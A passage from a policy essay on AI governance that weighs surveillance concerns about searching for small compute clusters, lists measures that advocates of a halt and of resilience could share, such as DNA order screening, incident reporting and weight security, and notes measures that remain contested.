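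These replies are convincing for large data centres, which have few owners and little connection to anyone's private life. They become less convincing as dangerous clusters get smaller. Finding sixteen chips means searching small businesses and university departments, and finding one means searching homes. An AI inspector might also be hacked, or its owner might change what it looks for. If several governments shared control of it, abuse would be harder, but one of them could block an inspection.

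The objection is therefore strongest against trying to restore control after research-capable models have spread. Before then, authorities can do a lot by watching a few factories, developers and large data centres. Someone who fears a surveillance state has a reason to support these limited controls early, if the law restricts what officials may collect and independent courts can enforce this. That person also has a reason to oppose the controls if they expect officials to keep lowering the threshold.

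### Measures that help either way

People who want a halt and people who would rather rely on resilience can agree on many measures. Fixing software flaws, screening DNA orders and stockpiling medical supplies protect against many dangers, including some unrelated to AI, and would also reduce the harm if a halt failed. Rules that make companies report serious incidents and protect employees who disclose them would let both groups see how fast AI research is accelerating, without giving anyone the power to stop it.

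Stronger protection for unreleased weights has similar appeal, because it keeps a halt possible and gives defenders the better models for longer. RAND estimates, in figures cited by IFP, that a small, highly secure data centre for running such models would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a full-scale one $277 million to $345 million. Those sums are tiny compared with what the leading companies spend on chips.

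Research on verification does not commit anyone to a treaty, and records of who buys advanced chips already help enforce export controls. Keeping these records is the most urgent of these measures, because officials can start research later but may never be able to trace chips sold without a record. Agreement does not extend to general bans on open models, searches for very small clusters, or threats to sabotage or bomb another country's data centres. These are justified only for someone who thinks a single undetected project could be catastrophic, and only if they would actually stop it.
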